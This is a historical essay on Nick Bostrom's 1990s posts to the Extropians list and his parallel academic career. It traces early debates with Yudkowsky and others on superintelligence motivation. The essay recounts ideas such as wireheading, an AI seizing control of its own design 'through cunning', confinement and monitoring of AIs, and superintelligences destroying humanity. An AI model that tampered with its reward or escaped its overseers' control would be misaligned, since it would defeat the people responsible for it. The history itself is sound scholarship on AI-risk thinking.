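# Nick Bostrom's membership of both the Extropians and academic philosophy, and what it shows about the origin of AI risk ideas

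## Who were the Extropians, and how did Bostrom come to belong to both them and academic philosophy?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Much of his work concerns existential risks, which are threats that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that one such threat is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In the 1990s Bostrom also belonged to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to live indefinitely, expected machines to outthink people, and talked mostly on an email list. He was writing a philosophy doctorate in London for most of his time on that list.

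Bostrom does not fit well into either of the two accounts people tend to give of where the idea of AI risk came from. In one, academic philosophers originated it. In the other, transhumanists, who think people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence, had already said it all, and academic philosophers legitimized it by giving it university posts, journals and publishers. Supporters of both accounts can cite Bostrom. His *Curriculum Vitae* credits his work with having "pioneered" the concept of existential risk, among other ideas. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) leans towards the second account. He writes that FHI brought superintelligent AI into serious academic study, and that Bostrom's joint byline with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, symbolised the entry of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas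 into academia. But Bostrom was already a doctoral student when he told the Extropians that a malicious machine might annihilate humanity, so it is hard to say whether the remark came from academic philosophy or from the Extropians. He was also a committed transhumanist himself, which makes him an unlikely example of a respectable outsider legitimizing a fringe group's ideas.

### The Extropy Institute and its list

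The Extropians gathered around Max More, who had left Oxford for Los Angeles in 1987 to take a doctorate in philosophy. Their journal, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, and More and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the mailing list. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined extropy, a play on entropy, as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. It set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which meant free markets and a deep suspicion of central control.

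Fear of technology had little place in this creed. More wrote that innovation "excites rather than frightens us", and he attacked environmentalists for their doomsday predictions. In a single sentence, he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and refused to stifle advancement. Anyone who came to the list to argue that artificial intelligence might kill everybody was therefore somewhat at odds with its official outlook. This complicates the legitimation story, because the Extropians' founding statement contained no doctrine of AI risk for a philosopher to make respectable. The list did, however, offer people willing to argue about the subject.

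The Extropians were also familiar with academic philosophy. The reading list that More appended to the principles includes David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, J. L. Mackie's *The Miracle of Theism* and two books by the philosopher of mind Paul Churchland, alongside Ayn Rand, Robert Heinlein, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (on nanotechnology) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (on robots that succeed us). Outsiders mostly noticed the group's free-market politics and enthusiasm for technology. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Five years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) of "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to push every kind of technology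 ahead as fast as possible. A young academic who wanted colleagues to take these subjects seriously would have had to contend with that reputation.

Several members matter to the later history of AI risk. Robin Hanson, an economist, was among the first people Bostrom argued with there. Hal Finney, a programmer who later became one of the earliest users of Bitcoin, was a regular correspondent. Ough counts three others as Extropians: Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist; Drexler, an engineer; and Yudkowsky, who often corresponded with Bostrom. Sandberg and Drexler both later worked at FHI, so the Oxford institute recruited partly from the same circle.

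### SL4

Yudkowsky thought the Extropians list was brilliant but not very useful. In April 1999 he announced a new list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point after which change would come too fast for anyone to foresee what followed. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999) called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent" of the new one and gave three recurring complaints about it: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. In response, Yudkowsky vetted every subscriber to the new list. He also barred discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, along with most philosophy and ethics, and sent people who wanted those subjects back to the Extropians. The stated aim was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, with no mention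 of danger, though many readers now know Yudkowsky chiefly for his warnings about AI.

SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", came afterwards and lasted longer. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former participant remembers Yudkowsky arguing that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, then splitting off a list from the Extropians for the most shocking material. Its main topic was artificial general intelligence, a machine with the range of a human mind. SL4 was running by February 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited Extropians to its first live chat and described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. The list favored advanced questions over repeated discussion of the basics.

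The split was friendly. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for that first meeting, and the two groups' chat rooms later ran on the same machine. SL4 disclaimed any formal affiliation on its chat page but acknowledged considerable overlap between the people in the two rooms. For the history of ideas, it makes sense to treat the two lists as one community with different rules for each list.

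### Bostrom's two careers, by date

Bostrom brought an unusual range of degrees to this group. According to his CV, his first degree, at Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence. He then took a master's in philosophy and physics at Stockholm and wrote a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London. Ough adds that he spent what little free time he had emailing and meeting fellow transhumanists. The academic dates below come from the CV unless another source is cited.

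- 1996: Bostrom began a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE). By 3 September he was posting to the Extropians, as Bostrom's *Re: Thinking about the future* (1996), his message on malicious AI, shows.
- 1997: In April, Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed from the LSE "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". In October he announced a website to the Extropians, and Bostrom, in *Foundations of Transhumanism*, recommended it as a site "for academic transhumanists".
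- 1998: In March, Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, circulated a short creed and thanked More, Sandberg and the philosopher David Pearce, among others, for comments. That year he and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), later renamed Humanity+.
- 1999: In November, Bostrom, in *RE: Posthumans in Nature*, was still signing his posts from the LSE.
- 2000: He completed the doctorate and moved to Yale as a lecturer, a post he held until 2002. On 5 December, Bostrom (2000), in *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*, offered the Extropians text from a transhumanist FAQ.
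- 2001: In the spring, Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, announced his paper on human extinction to the Extropians from Yale. In December, Bostrom (2001), in *The Simulation Argument*, sent another new paper to everything-list, a discussion list that had grown out of the same circle.
- 2002: In March the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the extinction paper. Oxford's repository entry for Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, carries a note that he was at Yale when it appeared.
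- 2003: Bostrom took up a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which ran until 2005. The same year's edition of the WTA's FAQ, Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, bore the faculty's name under his own.
- 2004: By 1 October he had written to SL4. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quotes the message and replies to it.
- 2005: In April, Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the movement's roots, again from an Oxford address. He founded FHI that year and ran it for the next nineteen.

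### Which memberships overlapped

Bostrom was an Extropian and an academic philosopher at the same time, posting to the Extropian list for almost all of his doctorate. His dated posts run from September 1996, when he had just arrived at the LSE, to November 1999, and he signed several of them with his department's full name. He also founded the WTA while he was a doctoral student.

Bostrom did not keep the two apart either. His 1997 paper on prediction was subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", and he offered his website of the same year to transhumanists who were academics or wanted to read like them. In another October 1997 post, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, he argued for "transhumanism" as the general word for people who "think *like us*", whether or not they were Extropians. The FAQ entry he quoted to the list in 2000 likewise describes Extropianism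 as one distinctive subset of transhumanist thought. He wrote as a member of the wider movement who was on good terms with its Californian wing, and perhaps he would not have chosen to call himself an Extropian.

Bostrom posted to the Extropians list for a little longer than he later recalled. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), he wrote that he posted occasionally "for a few years, while I was a student in London", but his posts from December 2000 and spring 2001 show that he continued after his doctorate. The surviving web copy of the extinction announcement dates from 28 May 2001, so he must have sent the message by then, and his known posts span about four and a half years. The messages are a better guide to dates than the apology, which he wrote under pressure, more than a quarter of a century after the email it concerned. He had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing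 material, and he published the apology to disown that email, in which he had used a racial slur. Oxford investigated and, in August 2023, accepted the apology as sincere.

The evidence that Bostrom was still active on the lists while he held his Oxford post is much weaker. It consists of a reply that Michael Wilson sent to SL4, the offshoot list, in October 2004. In the passage Wilson quotes, Bostrom tells subscribers that he has finished an essay, half-written since 2001, on how evolution might lead to dystopia. Wilson says he looks forward to Bostrom's talk at an ExtroBritannia event the following weekend. The exchange shows that Bostrom still thought of SL4 as an audience for new work while he was at Oxford, but it is weak evidence that he participated regularly. The safest reading is that his time on the lists and his Oxford post overlapped slightly.

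Bostrom gradually posted less, but his ties to transhumanism as a movement plainly continued at Oxford. The FAQ and the history both appeared under the university's name. His CV also lists a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More co-edited, published in 2013, when Bostrom had been running FHI for eight years.

### The archives as evidence

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in late July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and More reposted the principles for newer subscribers. It holds roughly 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people over some eight years. Bostrom remembers the list as unmoderated and very noisy, with "occasional interesting ideas" among much that was silly, mistaken or offensive. He adds that people have since developed the good ideas elsewhere and written them up more readably. If he is right, the archive is a reasonable place to look for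 early, rough versions of published arguments.

The authorship of a message is fairly secure when other people quoted it at the time. Bostrom signed the post of 3 September 1996 "Nicholas Bostrom", and within hours Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, quoted its conclusion under an LSE email address. The next morning, Bostrom answered an objection from Hanson in his second message, *Re: Thinking about the future* (1996). Three messages that fit together in tone and timing would be tedious to fake, and there is no obvious reason for anyone to have done so.

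The message dates need more care, because mail programs stamped each message with the date on the sender's computer, and some of those clocks were wrong. The index page for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, covers 1,633 messages with header dates from July 1996 to February 2036. A single header is therefore weak evidence in any dispute over who said something first, while a thread in which several people's clocks agree is considerably stronger evidence.

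The worst gap in the list's archive is at the beginning. The list was several years old by 1996, and in its early form it was private. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, told a newcomer that forwarding a post had always required its author's permission, so making a public archive would mean tracking down "a ton of people". He concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". Three years later another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, recalled that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told Yudkowsky to relax, because he had practically all of the list since it began "in 1991 or 1992" and believed a couple of others did too.

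Private copies may well survive, but the public archive lacks the list's first four or five years, so nobody can tell from it whether Bostrom was reading or posting before the summer of 1996. The same gap affects every claim to have stated an idea first, including his. A message from September 1996 proves that its author held a view by that date, but a paying subscriber might have said the same thing in 1993.

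## What did Bostrom argue about AI on the mailing lists?

After his September 1996 message about a malicious machine, most of what Bostrom wrote to the Extropians about AI concerned motivation. He asked what a superintelligence would want, whether that would change, and how much control its makers would have over its motives. He argued about these questions with Hanson, Yudkowsky and a few other subscribers for a little over two years, all while he was a doctoral student.

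### Rewards and goals, early 1997

On 28 January 1997, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians to consider a superintelligence with full control over its own machinery. It might rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program. It would also understand its own design about as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain. Bostrom called such a system "autopotent". He expected superintelligences to become autopotent because self-knowledge would come easily to them and they would gain power over themselves, either with our permission or through cunning.

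Suppose people tried to motivate such a system with pleasure and pain. They would set it a hard physics problem and promise it pleasure as a reward for the answer. But if the reward is all the system ultimately wants, it will notice that switching on the pleasure directly is much easier than doing the physics. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. It could then make the pleasure as intense as possible and keep it going indefinitely, and it would lose interest in everything else.

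In *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), Bostrom's remedy was to give the system an ultimate goal outside itself. If the machine's final aim is to solve the physics problem, feeling pleased or falsely believing it has the answer will not achieve that aim. Because the machine knows this, it has no reason to tamper with itself. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist.

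AI researchers now call the failure he described wireheading. In 1997 he treated it as an obstacle to getting useful work out of a machine, not as a danger to people. He also offered no method for giving a goal about the outside world to a system that learns only from its makers' signals. This leaves a large gap in his remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on filling it.

In the same message, Bostrom argued against a popular idea that superintelligences would be spiritual or intellectual types who enjoy contemplation for its own sake. He pointed out that a machine that can attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one, such as acquiring influence or computing power. He warned against assuming that the laws of human psychology would apply to such minds.

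He ended by predicting that once people and machines can choose their own desires, the desires they want to have will determine the ones they do have, and through those, more and more of the world. Anyone trying to predict the long run would therefore need to know the physical constraints and the higher-order desires of whoever held most power when the technology arrived. This is similar in spirit to the philosophy of prediction he proposed from the LSE that April.

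On 3 February, Hanson (1997) suggested another solution in *Superintelligences' motivation*. The system could prefer to keep some part of itself stable, so that it wants to do what you say and wants to keep wanting to. He credited the idea to *The Society of Mind*, a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Bostrom agreed the next day. He had classed a dislike of tampering with one's own motives as an external value, but now saw that it concerned the agent's inner workings.

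He therefore sorted goals again, by whether they concern the agent or the world, and by whether they concern a state or how it comes about. A person who just wants to believe a theorem has a goal about an internal state, while a person who wants to believe it as a result of checking that it is true also cares how the belief comes about. Wanting a complex world is a goal about an external state, and wanting one that evolved without human intervention adds a condition on its history. The exchange was short and friendly. Bostrom was a philosophy student, and the correction that improved his argument came from an economist citing a computer scientist.

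### The FAQ entry of August 1998

On 4 August 1998 Bostrom sent the list a draft answer to the question "What is superintelligence?" (*FAQ*, 1998). He defined it as an intellect far beyond the best human brains in almost every field, explicitly including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom (1997) had used nearly the same words the previous December in an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The definition left open whether the intellect would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or an augmented human brain, and whether it would be conscious.

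In the draft, Bostrom distinguished weak superintelligence from strong. Uploading, or copying a human mind onto a computer, might produce the weak kind: a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could think a thousand times as many thoughts. Strong superintelligence would be better in quality as well as speed. Bostrom observed that no amount of speeding up would turn a dog's brain into a human one. He admitted that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

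Many transhumanists, though by no means all, expected superintelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. Bostrom explained that it needed both hardware and software. For hardware, he relied on Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling of processor speed about every eighteen months, and on estimates of what was physically possible. For software, he looked to neuroscience. Researchers might learn the brain's architecture and learning rules, copy them in a neural network and let the machine learn from experience as a child does. Alternatively, genetic algorithms combined with older AI methods might produce a system much less like a brain.

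Near the end, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as the statistician I. J. Good had said in 1965. The big question for him was how to maximise the chances that it would benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought this question was far too broad for computer scientists alone, and he wanted economists, philosophers, military strategists, legislators and science-fiction writers to work on it too. He described it as perhaps the most important task the human species would ever face.

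That is a strong statement for an introductory text to a movement of optimists. In the next paragraph, Bostrom described how transhumanists hoped to become superintelligences themselves, by gradual augmentation or uploading, so he evidently saw no conflict between wanting superintelligence and worrying about it.

### Hanson's debate on the singularity, September 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had been speaking since the 1980s about a coming "singularity", which he expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it, so he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could also join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

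Hanson invited people well beyond the list's regulars, including Minsky, Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, but none of those four commented. The thirteen people who did were mostly those who already cared about the subject. They included Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, as well as the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin.

Bostrom began his comment by separating three claims that people ran together under the word "singularity": that technological change would become extremely fast, that somebody would create superintelligence, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He argued mostly against the third. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, he said, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, since we could not anticipate the effects of our actions on it.

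He thought we could know some things about superintelligence. It would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. Above all, people would create these minds and could influence their values, which would then shape the world because the minds would have the technology to impose them.

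Bostrom called one version of this idea the "track hypothesis". Each value that the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrives defines a possible end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events start down a track towards one of these end states, they continue until they reach it. We might struggle to describe the end state, because it is hard to work out, for example, how to arrange a universe to contain the most pleasure, but the future could still be partly predictable.

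In his comment, Bostrom argued that it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt against its given purpose and choose a worthier one. He thought this was at most a law of human psychology, which need not apply to a superintelligence. He saw "nothing implausible" about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. He thought a machine could acquire values its makers never intended, but only if they made a serious mistake, and he did not discuss how easy that mistake would be to make.

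Vinge accepted a fair amount of this. He agreed that the singularity was only one possible scenario, though he thought it among the more likely. He treated very fast change as a plausible side effect of superintelligence rather than a separate claim. He also agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex for people. His intuition was still that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted to Hanson that a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the years.

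Like Bostrom, Vinge talked about disaster. He told Brin that his concept of the singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and he told Sandberg that two states racing to superintelligence might cause a real extinction event.

The open discussion disappointed Hanson, and after about ten days he gave up trying to pin down Vinge's concept. Mitchell Porter, another of the commentators, joked that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin, and he listed among his results that "Nick Bostrom's 'singleton thesis' is correct". Bostrom used "singleton" to mean a single decision-making power at the top of the world, with no rival. The joke suggests that by September 1998 subscribers knew the idea, and knew it as Bostrom's, well enough to joke about it.

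### The argument with Yudkowsky, December 1998

Three months later Bostrom, then twenty-five, had to defend his view of machine values against the nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky, who thought that building values in was both dangerous and wrong. On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he did not trust the goals people are born with, which he said were left over from hunter-gatherer days. Anyone who put survival first, he argued, was merely embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He suspected that some goals were objectively right, much as what we see usually corresponds to real objects. Since he did not know which goals those were, he would help create an intelligence that could find out, and leave the decision to it.

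Yudkowsky also thought humanity would be safer if it reached the Singularity quickly. He argued that as technology improves, it takes fewer resources either to reach the Singularity or to destroy the world, and eventually a single person with nanotechnology could do either. No group could safely hold everyone else back, because the work would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. He thought delay would remove none of the dangers and would allow more time for a disaster to happen.

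Yudkowsky denied that he was proposing to kill anyone. In a passage that Paul Hughes, another subscriber, quoted on 6 December, Yudkowsky said he was only willing to accept that extermination might turn out to be ethically correct. He would defer to superintelligence on the question even if he knew that the answer would mean our deaths. He would be perfectly content if people could instead grow slowly into superintelligences themselves.

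Yudkowsky reasoned from the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom disputed this on 4 December. He argued that we may have no certain and detailed moral theory, but that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we already know a few truths like that, he said, it no longer follows that we should cause a singularity no matter what. It may matter morally that people now alive get the chance to live through it, in which case the timing matters too. Bostrom felt pretty sure that it would be right to wait a year if doing so would dramatically improve everybody's chances of survival.

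Bostrom expected Yudkowsky to call our wish to survive an accident of evolution. He answered that it might be, but that the laws of physics could be called arbitrary too and would be no less real. He wanted humanity first to put itself in a better position to decide what to do, through education, research, intelligence amplification and "idea futures", Hanson's proposal for betting markets on disputed questions. Superintelligence would come last, after people had thought a little harder about what could go wrong.

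Yudkowsky replied three hours later. He would commit only to a probability of at least 90 per cent that torture was not right, though he said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He parodied Bostrom's defence of human morality by imagining someone five hundred years ago defending the flat Earth on the grounds that "real" and "true" are only words in a human language. He feared that our morality was wrong as well as arbitrary.

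Bostrom said he did not much care when the Singularity came, so long as it came within the next thousand years or so. But he was in a hurry because each year of delay was another in which humanity could wipe itself out. He also pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, which might be a reason to push harder.

Yudkowsky then argued that if it was truly moral for people now alive to survive, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning and would ensure that those people survived. He admitted that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out except by trying it.

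Bostrom addressed that point directly, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted most of his answer in a reply of 6 December. Bostrom was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral. He argued that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to *recognise* good and bad, but its motivation to act on that knowledge would depend on how moral or altruistic it was. He therefore thought people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably attached to a moral system that highly valued human survival.

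Moral philosophers have a standard distinction between judging that something is right and being moved to do it, and have argued about how the two are connected at least since Hume. Bostrom used the distinction on a mailing list to answer a claim about machines that few philosophers in 1998 would have thought worth answering. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he named the more general claim the "orthogonality thesis": more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His December 1998 claim is narrower, since he denied only that intelligence guarantees moral motivation. His park bench example from three months earlier comes closer to the full thesis.

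Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the makers got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted, since the machine might then remove the source of the conflict. He also asked whether Bostrom could define "human". If a machine had too rigid a definition and a strong goal of keeping humans alive, he argued, people might live for billions of years, unable to upload or even relieve their boredom. They would scream until their minds gave out and continue screaming after that, and Yudkowsky would have preferred a quick death.

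He argued that the problem went beyond this example. As the machine improved itself, errors in its initial values would either cancel out, in which case it would arrive at the correct moral choices anyway, or build up, in which case nobody could say where it would finish. He put the chance that built-in constraints would lead to a paradise that people could not otherwise have at 1 per cent. Even then, somebody would have to forbid human intelligence enhancement or impose the same constraints on people, and lasting constraints on people would cut the odds by another factor of a hundred, to one in ten thousand. He wanted to program the machine to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of them, and he considered making sure that it would be kind to us as immoral as torturing children to death.

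Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed less about delay than their tone suggests. Bostrom accepted that sooner was usually better, but he could imagine circumstances, depending for instance on the state of nanotechnology, in which it would be worth waiting to take more precautions. Yudkowsky thought circumstances could change how harmful a delay was but could never make it beneficial. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop and that might run over people who tried to slow it down.

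Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out what our moral system was, and how we meant it to apply in particular cases. People still had to define a moral system that valued our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He wrote that if we got this wrong, "then possibly we're fucked." But he rated the risk of Yudkowsky's endless hell as pretty slim, and thought that smart safeguards could make it slimmer, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision.

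Bostrom also adopted the truck metaphor, saying that people should latch on to the truck early, before it picked up speed, and try to get into the driver's seat. He suggested that he and Yudkowsky agree to disagree about whether favouring humans was immoral. Even if it were slightly immoral, he said, he would still do it, simply because we want to survive, and he would not vote for a policy of engineering our own martyrdom. He argued that the universe had enough resources to spare some for humans who declined to upload. He also gave Yudkowsky a reason to agree that didn't require him to change his moral views. If human life turned out to have great moral value after all, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did, so sparing us was a wise insurance policy.

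Bostrom had the stronger argument about motivation. Yudkowsky's plan worked only if a mind that found the correct moral answers would also act on them, and he offered only the hope that self-improvement would converge on the truth. On specification, Yudkowsky was more convincing, because the machine would have to interpret a democratic clause too, and that clause needs a definition of "human" as much as the rest does. Bostrom's more promising suggestion was that the machine would understand what people meant, but he did not explain how people would make it *care* what they meant. Yudkowsky later gave up his position on motivation but continued to raise the worry about specification.

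When Yudkowsky demanded to discuss how one might control a superintelligence, Bostrom said the topic was interesting and that he hoped to write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday, though he seems not to have done so. The day after Bostrom's message, another subscriber, John Clark, objected that nobody can hardwire security into a mind much cleverer than their own. Bostrom replied that the trick was to avoid coercion altogether and choose values such that the superintelligence would not want to hurt us: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police."

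### "Posthuman mind control", February and March 1999

The argument resumed over the transhumanist FAQ. In the draft, Bostrom suggested making tolerance and respect for human well-being core elements of a superintelligence's programming, as part of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky asked for a note saying that some people considered this a hideous mistake in programming terms and also questioned its morality. He spoke for himself and a subscriber named Billy Brown, and thought the roboticist Hans Moravec might agree with them. On 21 February Bostrom looked up Moravec's views. In his new book *Robot*, Moravec wanted laws requiring manufacturers to build robots "securely nice", and he called it a matter of life and death that robots get no vote on the laws governing them. He expected robots to supersede us eventually, but thought we could arrange a comfortable retirement first.

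Brown objected that programming a fully sentient posthuman with a fixed morality was mind control, no different from doing it to our own children or to each other. Bostrom replied on 23 February that parents shape their children's values all the time and have a responsibility to do so. Leaving a being as powerful as a posthuman unshaped, he argued, would be like handing nuclear weapons to a clever and egomaniac toddler. Changing an adult against their will is wrong, he said, because the adult already exists and has rights to violate. But before a machine exists, he argued, there is nobody to coerce. We are only choosing among possible persons, and we may choose one who would be happy with its values and have a life worth living.

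Brown also doubted that the programming would last, since a self-modifying mind could rewrite it. Bostrom replied that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, much as people do not try to abolish their survival instinct when they learn that it is a product of evolution. The next day he added that such a being would be free to think about morality and able to alter its fundamental values, but would not *want* to alter them. When Brown then suggested teaching such minds to understand human moral codes thoroughly, Bostrom insisted that understanding was not enough and "the will must also be there". He thought machines short of superintelligence would also need cruder safeguards, such as instincts that stopped a household robot from performing certain actions.

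Brown then described a more concrete failure, in which a machine that starts from the rule that harming humans is wrong might extend it to all living things, decide that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person, and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom wrote on 25 February that he thought people could easily avoid such surprises by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its human creators intended them. Paradoxically, the problem would be easier with a superintelligence than with a simpler machine, because people could state its values in ordinary language. The word "easily" looks optimistic because the desire to follow our intentions is itself a value that somebody has to install correctly, a problem that had already come up in December.

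Meanwhile Yudkowsky praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that were "reasonably alien", but doubted that superintelligences would have goals, which he regarded as a quirk of human brains. Bostrom disagreed on 27 February, arguing that to act intelligently is to act with a purpose, so a system without goals could not behave intelligently. He thought a system could do without emotions, however, like a cold, shrewd commander who feels nothing and still knows exactly what he is trying to achieve.

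Yudkowsky made a better objection the next day, arguing that people switch fundamental values all the time, for example whenever they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and by 1999 to doing what is right. Bostrom replied on 1 March that fundamental values could change, but almost never by rational choice. They might shift at puberty, for instance, or a professed value might turn out never to have been fundamental. He found "do what is right" nearly as vacuous as "do what is the best thing to do".

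When pressed for a definition, Bostrom invented a robot called RatioBot on 3 March. It exists on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list of descriptions of possible states of its universe, each paired with a number, the "value" of that state. The other simulates every sequence of actions the robot could take over its next ten moves, compares the results with the list, and performs the sequence that leads to the highest number. A cleverer model, RatioBotII, has a third part that looks further ahead and sets useful subgoals. These subgoals can change as the robot's plans change, but nothing in its reasoning gives it cause to edit the list, which holds its fundamental values.

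The example clarifies Bostrom's meaning but also shows the limits of his argument. He had said he was tempted to *define* a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change. On that definition, a machine will by definition not deliberately abandon its fundamental values, but the machines people actually build may not have values of that kind. Yudkowsky pressed this point that night. He thought human purposes are more like beliefs, which we revise when their justification fails. He also thought that any facts, goals or reasoning methods people programmed into a machine would be wrong, and that the machine would eventually replace them. Bostrom had already conceded that human-level AIs with muddled values might go astray in this way. On 4 March he called the matter an open question and guessed that, with enough care, we could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate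 us.

The two also discussed which AIs might exterminate humanity. On 28 February Bostrom had suggested that confinement or close monitoring should be enough for AIs of about human level, and that the danger came from "seriously superhuman malicious intellects". But he also described how competition might produce selfish AIs, indifferent to humans, that would annihilate humanity and take its resources. Yudkowsky did not see who would be dumb enough to build an AI that wanted to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom suspected that many people would.

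Yudkowsky promised not to let selfish, badly programmed machines of less than human intelligence wipe people out. When Bostrom asked about machines of more than human intelligence, Yudkowsky answered on 2 March that he was content to let them judge for themselves. He said he would actively oppose any attempt to destroy humanity, but any being clever enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake ought to be able to succeed in spite of him.

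The scenario of September 1996 required a machine that was hostile to humanity, but by the end of March 1999 Bostrom could describe a danger that required no malice. Brown had argued that a machine that quickly became vastly powerful would move on to technologies so exotic that it could hardly care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied in a single sentence on 27 March that if the machine was even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless we had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical.

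### SL4

Bostrom's participation in SL4 is thinly documented. The best evidence that he wrote to the list is still Michael Wilson's reply of October 2004. His name also appears in other people's messages. In May 2004, Emerson (2004) posted *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin from the Singularity Institute, which employed Yudkowsky. It listed Bostrom as a speaker at that summer's TransVision conference in Toronto. SL4 subscribers therefore had reason to know who he was, but this isn't evidence that he argued with them about AI. Only his arguments with the Extropians are securely documented.

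## Why did Bostrom co-found the World Transhumanist Association?

While he was arguing about machine values on the Extropians list, Bostrom was also setting up the World Transhumanist Association. He wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and to be taken seriously by universities. He announced both aims in the winter of 1997–98, in the second year of his doctorate.

### The argument over anarcho-capitalism

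In October 1997 a subscriber who was helping to start a transhumanist group in the Netherlands asked the Extropians how extropy differed from transhumanism. Bostrom replied on 30 October, in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, that extropianism included the political doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". Anarcho-capitalists want markets to do everything governments now do. On this definition, all extropians were transhumanists, but many transhumanists were not extropians. He also mentioned that he would meet David Pearce that Sunday to plan a transhumanist association for Britain.

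Max More called Bostrom's definition of extropianism misleading. He said the Extropian Principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea, let alone anarcho-capitalism, although nobody could believe in spontaneous order and also want an all-powerful state. The next day Bostrom agreed that what he had written was confused, apologised, and redefined extropianism as transhumanism plus the claim that More's principles are right.

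He still asked More whether an extropian had to at least think that something broadly like libertarianism was good, since subscribers seemed to treat it as one of the list's "basics". He also asked whether someone could be an extropian if they supported a worldwide dictatorship because they believed nothing else could prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on earth.

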